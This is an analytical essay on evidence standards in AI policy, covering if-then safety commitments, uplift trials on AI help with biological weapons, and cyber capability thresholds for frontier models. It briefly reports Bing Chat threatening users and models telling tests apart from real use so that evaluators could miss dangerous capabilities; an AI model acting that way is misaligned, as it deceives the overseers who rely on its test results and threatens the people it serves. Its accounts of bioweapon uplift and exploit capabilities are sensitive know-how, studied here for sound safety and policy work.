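In September 2024, seventeen academics, including Narayanan and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). It argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but it defines neither phrase. It calls for research on the marginal risk of everything from discrimination and scams to biological weapons and "extreme risks". It also objects that no solid evidence supports the compute thresholds that the European Union and the Biden administration had chosen.

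Transformer, an AI policy publication, took the sudden popularity of "evidence-based policy" to imply that governments should leave catastrophic risks alone until people learn more about them. This is a fair reading of some who use the phrase, but it doesn't fit the 2024 proposal by Bommasani and colleagues very well. They expect significantly more powerful and risky models in the near future, and they want an early-warning system that includes laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities, so that society has time to respond before anyone crosses "predefined red lines".

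Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter standard in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (December 2024). He argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. His standard applies to any new kind of rule, while the academics apply theirs only to highly committal ones.

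Casado also defines marginal risk more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues do, as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy". If AI doubled the success rate of an ordinary email scam, Kapoor and colleagues would count the increase as marginal risk. Under Casado's definition it probably wouldn't count, because the scam is familiar and existing law already covers it.

Casado's reasons are mostly historical. Every computer system is already subject to rules that governments developed over decades, and he thinks attempts to go further, such as building backdoors into encryption, have always failed. He recalls that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that others expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 presidential election. He thinks neither fear came true. These examples are a good reason to check claims of danger before acting on them, but they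 provide little evidence about the safety of a much more capable model. Casado also offers no study of marginal risk to support his own conclusion that AI appears "tremendously safe".

According to Fortune (2024), he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, and that he should be a voice in the conversation but not drive it. In a podcast from his firm, a16z, he argues for regulating how people use AI rather than how developers build it. That would rule out almost any legal capability threshold, because a capability is a property of the model, not of the person using it.

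### The three parts of a precautionary rule

Every precautionary rule specifies a harm to avoid, how much people must know before they act, and a remedy. People can agree on two of these and still disagree about the third. The table sets out Casado's standard, the 2024 proposal, Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons advice and precautionary activation in these terms.

| | Harm | Knowledge required | Remedy |
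|---|---|---|---|
| Casado | A new class of risk | The marginal risk of AI over existing computer systems | New regulation for AI |
| The 2024 proposal | Any, from discrimination to extreme risks | Evidence that meets a high standard | "Highly committal" policy |
| Karnofsky's tripwire | An attack with a catastrophic weapon | The model can give a novice effective advice | Safeguards against misuse and theft, or no deployment |
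| Precautionary activation | The same attack | Tests can't rule the capability out | The same safeguards |

How much someone needs to know depends on the harm and the remedy. Let q be the probability, given the test results, that a model has the dangerous capability. Let s be the probability that the capability would lead to a catastrophe if nobody added safeguards, and L the loss if it did. The earlier term D, the harm that safeguards would prevent, is then s × L, provided they work perfectly. C is still the cost of the safeguards and R the extra risk they create. A developer who has the test results and must decide now will pay C and R whether or not the capability is really there, so the safeguards are worth having when

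q × s × L > C + R.

If, for illustration, L is $100 billion and s is 1 percent, the expected loss from an unprotected capability is $1 billion. Safeguards costing $100 million in all are then worthwhile once q exceeds 10 percent. If they cost only $10 million, q need only exceed 1 percent. More expensive remedies therefore need stronger evidence, and "highly committal" is a reasonable, if vague, label for them.

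But if s is one in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and the $100 million safeguards aren't worth their cost even if the capability is certain. Testing a model helps to estimate q but provides almost no information about s.

### A measured capability in place of a known harm

To act on an if-then commitment, a developer needs evidence that a model can do a particular thing, but not that AI has caused a catastrophe or soon will. Whether this meets the critics' standard of evidence or merely avoids it depends on the test and the critic.

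An uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group who have the same resources without it, comes close to what Kapoor and colleagues want as evidence of marginal risk. OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks include a similar requirement. Exam questions don't provide this comparison, and a model can do well on them by knowing what is in any university library.

Even a perfect uplift study covers only part of the method, because it measures how much the model helps with a task but not how well existing defences would stop the attack or how easily governments could improve them. The developer's threat model has to cover the rest of the path from the task to the catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that part for biological weapons. A developer who presents a capability result as if it showed that a catastrophe was likely evades their standard.

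Demanding observed harm would be unreasonable, though, when the harm is a catastrophe, because that evidence wouldn't exist until the first disaster. Many people on the evidence-first side don't demand it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats modelling, simulations, comparisons with past cases and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. By that standard, a good capability test could be enough to justify a restriction if it came with a well-supported account of how the capability would lead to harm. That probably wouldn't satisfy Casado, who complains that discussion of marginal risk still consists of "research questions and hypotheticals".

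Activating safeguards as a precaution is harder to reconcile with either standard. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This practice puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe, the reverse of what evidence-first critics want.

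The best defence of this practice is that the safeguards were mild. The companies still released the models, and most of their customers had no reason to ask about pathogens. When C is low, even a fairly small q can justify the safeguards, unless s is tiny. It would be much harder to defend a ban on release based on the same standard of knowledge.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, say evidence is indispensable but object that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the evidence itself is biased. Developers decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant produced threats against some of its users, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report that other researchers could learn from.

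Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice in the associations it makes tends to remain. A good safety record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

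They also point out that the companies facing regulation do or pay for much of the research on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a later study of public comments to American federal agencies, found that the amount and type of evidence differed significantly between kinds of commenter. Those from universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law, so what a regulator learns depends partly on who comments.

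The more heated part of the paper is about delay. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They set these beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that future AI regulation might affect, including Meta and several start-ups. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the companies.

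Readers should know about such ties, but neither the ties nor the similar wording shows that the argument is wrong. People ask for more evidence when they want to stall, but also when the science is thin. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges another limit to the comparison with tobacco, which is that some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their own products. A cynical explanation is that they want regulators to turn to them for guidance. If so, industry influence could bias the evidence towards exaggerating catastrophic risks as well as hiding them.

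Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a rule that food must carry a nutrition label. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, which usually costs much less and produces the missing knowledge.

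They list fifteen goals of this kind. Governments could, for example, make developers register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents, document their security and let outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the fifteen and that the United States and Britain had each met one, by setting up a government AI institute. They use the same reasoning to defend compute thresholds. If a law uses compute only to decide who must register, a badly chosen threshold makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

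One objection is that information gathered this way could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their claim that all fifteen goals are "fully risk-agnostic" is less convincing, because anyone assessing an AI system's risks has to decide which risks to look for, and a list of catastrophes could shape that decision just as it shapes a company's thresholds.

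This reply supports the tests in if-then commitments much more than the safeguards. A law requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results would be process regulation, while a law barring a model's release after a bad result would be substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues allow that thin evidence can be a reason to wait before passing substantive regulation.

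The evidence-first academics have since moved closer to this view, or at least stated it more clearly. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., *Science*, 2025) concentrates on how policy can produce evidence faster. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani said that governments could encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results. They could also give legal protection to researchers who test models in good faith. He acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to stymie governance, and said that standards of evidence differ between fields, since health policy may rely on randomised trials and economic policy on forecasts.

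If Casado's standard covers process regulation too, governments would have to understand marginal risk before they could require the disclosures and tests that would help them understand it. They would depend on whatever companies chose to publish.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem behind this dispute the "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. Their report recommends no particular policy, which may be why people who disagree about policy could work on it together. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper were in its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

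The evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Pre-deployment tests have also become harder to trust. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. But models also tend to do better on tests than in practice, so a worrying result may overstate the danger. Under an if-then commitment, q will therefore often be neither high nor low enough to settle whether to apply the safeguards. A developer who followed Karnofsky would apply them anyway, whereas an evidence-first critic would want a better test.

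### Whether the alternative is conditional too

A government can avoid some of the dilemma by preparing now and deciding in advance what evidence would justify a restriction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American federal agency, proposed this for open-weight models in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, its July 2024 report to President Biden. The report uses a demanding version of marginal risk. A risk counts only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones and greater than the risk from other technologies. It must also come from future open models, beyond what people can already do with the ones they have downloaded.

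NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. Some indicators are capabilities of AI models, and others are conditions in society, such as how easily people can buy the materials for a weapon. NTIA wanted officials to include unlikely risks, so a risk doesn't have to be probable to get a threshold.

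NTIA illustrates the idea in an appendix, using a weapon as the example. Officials would estimate how much training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and where that person could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the suggested response is for the government to consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and materials from a lightly regulated supplier, the suggested response is to do nothing. NTIA offers these responses only as an example of how officials might decide.

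NTIA's if-then rule starts from much the same threat model as Karnofsky's tripwire, in which a person with limited expertise gets advice from an AI about a weapon. So a cautious, evidence-first policy can also use catastrophic scenarios as triggers. NTIA included this one even though it wrote that no current model gave any more help with such weapons than information already on the internet.

Karnofsky's developer must then apply the safeguards or stop, whereas NTIA's officials should only "consider" intervening. To intervene, they would have to find that the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, so open release remains the default. They could also act outside the AI industry, for instance by restricting materials, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience.

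The 2024 proposal is conditional too. It calls for a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as specific model capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policy responses. According to the proposal, this could help people make progress even if they can't agree how likely the outcomes are, which is very nearly Karnofsky's neutrality argument. But the proposal doesn't fill in any of the blueprint, and Casper and colleagues call the blueprint and the other milestones "unworkably vague". Casado offers no equivalent and doesn't say how much marginal risk would change his mind.

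A conditional plan achieves little if nobody gathers the evidence. NTIA admitted that the American government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind its report in January 2025. NTIA also warned that the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after the model's release, when nobody can take the weights back. It proposed watching closed models, because open ones tend to match them within months or years, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. An agency would have to evaluate the evidence, choose a response and put it into effect within that time.

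## The biological weapons threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that biological weapons are a real risk, so the argument over this threshold is about how much an AI model adds to that risk. Researchers have tried to measure this several times, and their results differ greatly depending on whether participants worked at a computer or in a laboratory. Developers began applying safeguards before the most informative results were available.

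### From threat model to trigger

Karnofsky's weapons tripwire rests on four claims. A person with the right experience could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get. Such an expert might also be able to guide a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video. Few people have this expertise, and even fewer would want to use it this way. An AI model that could replace the expert would therefore greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack.

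Each part of the trigger comes from these claims. The actor is a novice, who Karnofsky suggests might have $50,000 and six months. The bottleneck is expertise, rather than money or materials. A model crosses the threshold when its interactive advice gives the novice a substantial chance of success. OpenAI similarly rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, though this definition includes no number.

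Someone who thought attackers were limited by something else would set a different threshold. If most attackers fail for lack of hands-on skill, a model could answer every question correctly and still add little to the risk. Tests on novices may also detect the danger too late if trained biologists pose the greater risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

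Developers mostly test models on tasks easier than the real one, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do the real one. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards start before a model reaches the threshold, partly because better prompting or new tools might bring out abilities that the testers missed. Because of the easier tests and the buffer, developers in practice trigger safeguards well below their written threshold.

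### The evidence up to early 2025

In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published the results of an exercise in which small teams acted as attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had the internet and one of two language models, while others had only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above them. RAND announced that current AI did not meaningfully increase the risk of such an attack.

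RAND tested the teams' plans and didn't require them to make anything. The teams also used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study partly measured the safeguards. Still, Karnofsky cited the result later that year as evidence that even the best models probably weren't dangerous yet. At that point, proponents and critics of thresholds agreed about what existing models could do.

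Peppin and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They considered two threat models: language models supplying information and planning, and specialised AI tools helping to design new biological material. They found that research on both was early, often speculative and limited in its methods, and that the available models posed no immediate risk. They wanted sounder threat models and more rigorous tests of them. Kapoor and Bommasani were among the co-authors, as was Casper, who soon afterwards argued against demanding a high standard of proof.

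By early 2025, the easy tests were no longer reassuring. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported results from a test of solving practical problems in virus laboratories, with questions whose answers are hard to find online. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. Until then, developers could point out that models did worse than experts, which had been a large part of the case for ruling out the danger.

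### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether such scores translate into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

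Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial came closer than RAND's exercise to measuring what the models could do without safeguards.

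Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced that chance or more than doubled it.

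Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes than they saw, assuming that about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the control group would complete the core tasks. The specialists and skilled forecasters they surveyed expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the control group to do so. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests that a 90 percent chance would require around 900 people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with about 76 people in each group and 6 percent of them succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

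The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants had an equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire materials, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In other ways it may understate how much AI can help a novice. Participants had eight weeks rather than Karnofsky's six months, and only four hours of training in using AI. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

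The trial is still the best available check on whether the models of mid-2025 had reached Karnofsky's tripwire, and it suggests that they hadn't. The tripwire is a more than 10 percent chance of completing the whole path to an attack, and in the trial 5.2 percent completed a shorter and easier path. But that was only four people, and the true rate for people like those in the trial could plausibly have been as high as 13 percent.

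### Better advice since then

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

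*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found a less clear split between knowledge, which AI can supply, and manual skill, which it can't, than this and the Active Site trial together suggest. The analysis is based on a rereading of participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before any handwork, participants had to choose the right materials and method, a purely analytical step. The original coding had 56 people in the AI group choosing correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those went on to succeed.

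Of the people who got past the analysis, about a fifth then managed the handwork on the original count and 41 percent on the new one. Many people in the AI group had failed because a model gave them bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Sixty people had got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had received correct advice and succeeded at the 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in other ways. Even so, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a 2026 model, and nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with newer models.

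Other recent evidence points the same way, though less directly. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, two scientists at RAND showed in December 2025 that commercial models could help with the hardest stage of assembling a known virus. Less than two years earlier, RAND had found that AI gave no meaningful help. Anthropic reported in 2026, with its Claude Mythos Preview model, that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable. No published trial has tested whether experts gain as much in a laboratory.

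Earlier trials compared AI models with the internet, but one developer has compared its model with another AI model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, meant to estimate marginal risk, in which novices wrote plans for making a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing open model. Reflection treats the trial as only one piece of evidence because it involved no laboratory work and its results weren't statistically significant. If every developer compares its model with the latest open one, each release could add very little while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

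### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the estimate of uplift. Suppose an attack requires five steps, a novice has a 30 percent chance at each, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance at the next. The novice completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If AI multiplies the chance at every step by 1.4, to 42 percent, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.42⁵, or 1.3 percent. A modest improvement at each step therefore makes the attack more than five times as likely to succeed.

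The attack's chance of success would be 0.05 percent at the lower end of Hong and colleagues' interval, 0.74, and 30 percent at the upper end, 2.62. So the trial is compatible with AI making the attack much less likely to succeed or over a hundred times more likely. These extremes are exaggerated, because they assume that AI has its lowest or highest plausible effect on all five steps at once. The table shows how much this chance also depends on the structure of the attack.

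| Invented attack | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps, uplift of 1.4 on each | 0.24% | 1.3% |
| Five independent steps, uplift of 1.4 on one | 0.24% | 0.34% |
| Ten independent steps, uplift of 1.4 on each | 0.0006% | 0.02% |
| Five steps that succeed or fail together, uplift of 1.4 | 30% | 42% |

People on both sides use this sort of arithmetic. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, have less than a 1 percent chance of all succeeding. She concludes that the odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of the steps. That follows if AI mainly helps with early research, as she thinks. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 on one step, the overall chance rises from 0.8 to 1.1 percent, but if it does so on all seven, the overall chance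 reaches 8 percent.

Hong and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that the steps are independent. If they were, a 1.4-fold uplift on each of the three core tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The study's statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold uplift for the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. People who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at the next, so the chances don't simply multiply. This correlation makes the relative effect of AI smaller. But it should worry Olvera's readers more than it reassures them, because it also makes a novice's chance of success without AI higher than multiplying the separate chances would give.

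These choices can decide whether the safeguards are worth having. Suppose an attack would cause $100 billion in losses, as in the earlier illustration, and ten people will seriously attempt one. If an attack takes five steps and AI provides uplift on each, the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises from 2.4 to 12 percent, which adds about $10 billion in expected losses. With ten steps, AI adds about $165 million. If a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model provides this uplift, the added losses fall to $1 billion and about $16 million. Safeguards costing $100 million are then clearly worthwhile if an attack takes five steps, but clearly not if it takes ten.

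Nobody knows how many attempts there would be either. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research group on resilience, says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a large number of people might if it were easy. A laboratory trial can't settle that disagreement. The biological threat model therefore combines quantities that researchers can measure fairly well with others they can hardly measure.

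### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI both activated their biological safeguards in 2025 without having shown that their models had the capability those safeguards were meant for. Anthropic went first, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its earlier models had ASL-2 protections, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires stronger barriers to misuse and enough security to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

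Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, and its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to. The policy requires the protections when a model reaches the threshold and, as a precaution, when the company hasn't established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them when its best model still didn't need them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

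Anthropic did have some evidence of danger. Zhang and colleagues write that the company's own trials had found notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the decision. They also say that earlier uplift studies had only around eight to ten participants.

In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology. The company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this threshold, and called the decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) reported that the model's safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them, although the company couldn't be sure the model would help a novice. The following month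 OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in almost the same words.

People who work on biosecurity mostly approved of the rating. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, presented it as an example for other developers because OpenAI hadn't waited for definitive evidence. An evidence-first critic would object to the rating for the same reason.

### What the doubter ends up paying

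Karnofsky's assurance that doubters would bear little burden beyond evaluations holds only if f, the probability of a false alarm, is low. Requiring safeguards whenever developers "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability pushes f towards 1. Quick tests could rule the capability out only while models did badly on them, and once models outscored virologists, developers had no quick replacement. A capable new model would then trigger the safeguards whether or not it could help anyone make a weapon.

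The burden that thresholds place on someone who doubts the risk now depends on the quality of the tests, although it was supposed to depend on whether the capability appeared. Active Site's trial began a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. It included Claude Opus 4 and, from partway through, GPT-5, both of which their developers had treated as possibly dangerous. The trial found no significant benefit from the models it tested, so a doubter could reasonably say that this looks like a false alarm.

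Karnofsky never promised that f would be low, and the buffer he recommends makes false alarms more likely. The trial didn't rule out the capability either, because it had little chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. So the developers kept to the commitment as written. But the argument that persuaded doubters depended on the tests being able to show that a harmless model is harmless, and since 2025 they mostly haven't been able to do that.

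One problem is that "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how much certainty is required. A developer could fix this by committing to treat the capability as absent if a trial of a given size showed, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 10 percent of novices succeed with the model's help. A doubter would then know what evidence would make the precautions unnecessary, and could offer to pay for the trial.

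### Cheap safeguards and slow proof

Supporters of precaution reply that such narrow safeguards place little burden on the doubter. This is partly right, but the safeguards do have drawbacks. METR's author counts wrongly refused scientific questions as one, which will matter more as models become more useful to scientists. He thinks developers can reduce such errors by deploying safeguards early and learning from customers' complaints.

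Safeguards also have to work to justify even a small burden. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be relevant to weapons, despite the models' protections. That is a poor result for the safeguards of the time but weak evidence against the newer ones, because most of the models in the study predated the 2025 decisions and only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4.

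Supporters also reply that proof would come too late. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to organise and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Safeguards can also take months to build, so a developer that started only after a trial showed danger would leave its model exposed in the meantime. METR's author therefore wants developers to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them.

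He doesn't think every release must wait for a trial. If a company keeps control of a model, it can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This weakens the argument from delay for the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. But the first reply fails for those models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A developer that "cannot rule out" the risk from an open model has no easy precaution and must either release the model or withhold it.

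### Tests that can count against the threat model

The charge that this threshold presupposes a speculative catastrophe is weaker because experiments could produce evidence against that catastrophe. Karnofsky describes one that needs no AI, in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by text message while they attempt harmless laboratory tasks. If the novices still failed, expertise wouldn't be the main bottleneck, and a model's score on virology questions would matter much less. He mentions as a side benefit that such experiments might show whether the basic account of the risk is right.

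Active Site's trial has already moved opinion in this way. METR's author reports that the trial's results surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis is a reason to raise those estimates again for newer models. Research is thus slowly starting to resolve the uncertainty about a risk that was speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

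It is less clear that the same evidence would lead a developer to remove the safeguards. An if-then commitment states when safeguards must be added, but it need not state when they can be removed. A company has little to gain from removing protections that most of its customers never notice, and it would be blamed if removing them turned out to be a mistake. Without a stated condition for removal, a doubter who was right about a model could have to put up with its safeguards for as long as the company offers it.

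## The cyberattack threshold

Testers can measure an AI model's ability to carry out cyberattacks much more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons. They can build a network of computers, tell a model to take it over and watch how far it gets. This makes cyberattacks a good case for checking what became of a capability that once looked hypothetical. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an article by the AI testing firm Irregular, reports that models used to fail expert-designed challenges consistently, and that many people discussing AI-run cyber operations treated them as a "largely speculative concern".

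### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber thresholds. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, a model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes the bottlenecks that stop people from scaling up cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the work of finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

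OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the higher threshold, Critical. It can find zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't know about) in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

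The High threshold mostly concerns attackers who lack the labour or skill to attack on a large scale, while the Critical threshold concerns attacks that might succeed even against good defences.

A Critical rating also has consequences before release. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI decides what is adequate, so the halt can be short.

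### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first to cross it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the rating was a precaution, as the High rating in biology had been. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and "trusted access" to the model's advanced abilities.

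*After Mythos*, an article from the American AI policy group ARI, mentions an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards that the model's rating called for. OpenAI then extended its High cyber safeguards to general-purpose models, starting with the one described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold.

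By then OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control.

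OpenAI had now demonstrated a dangerous ability, whereas in February it had only failed to rule one out. The rating still took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's main examples were one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. But a working exploit is unusually good evidence, because the people who maintain the software can check it by running it.

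OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release only 25 days after its first warning. When the company tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra's training didn't stop every attempt, OpenAI also relied on monitoring to catch misuse.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

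The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, to test AI models. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

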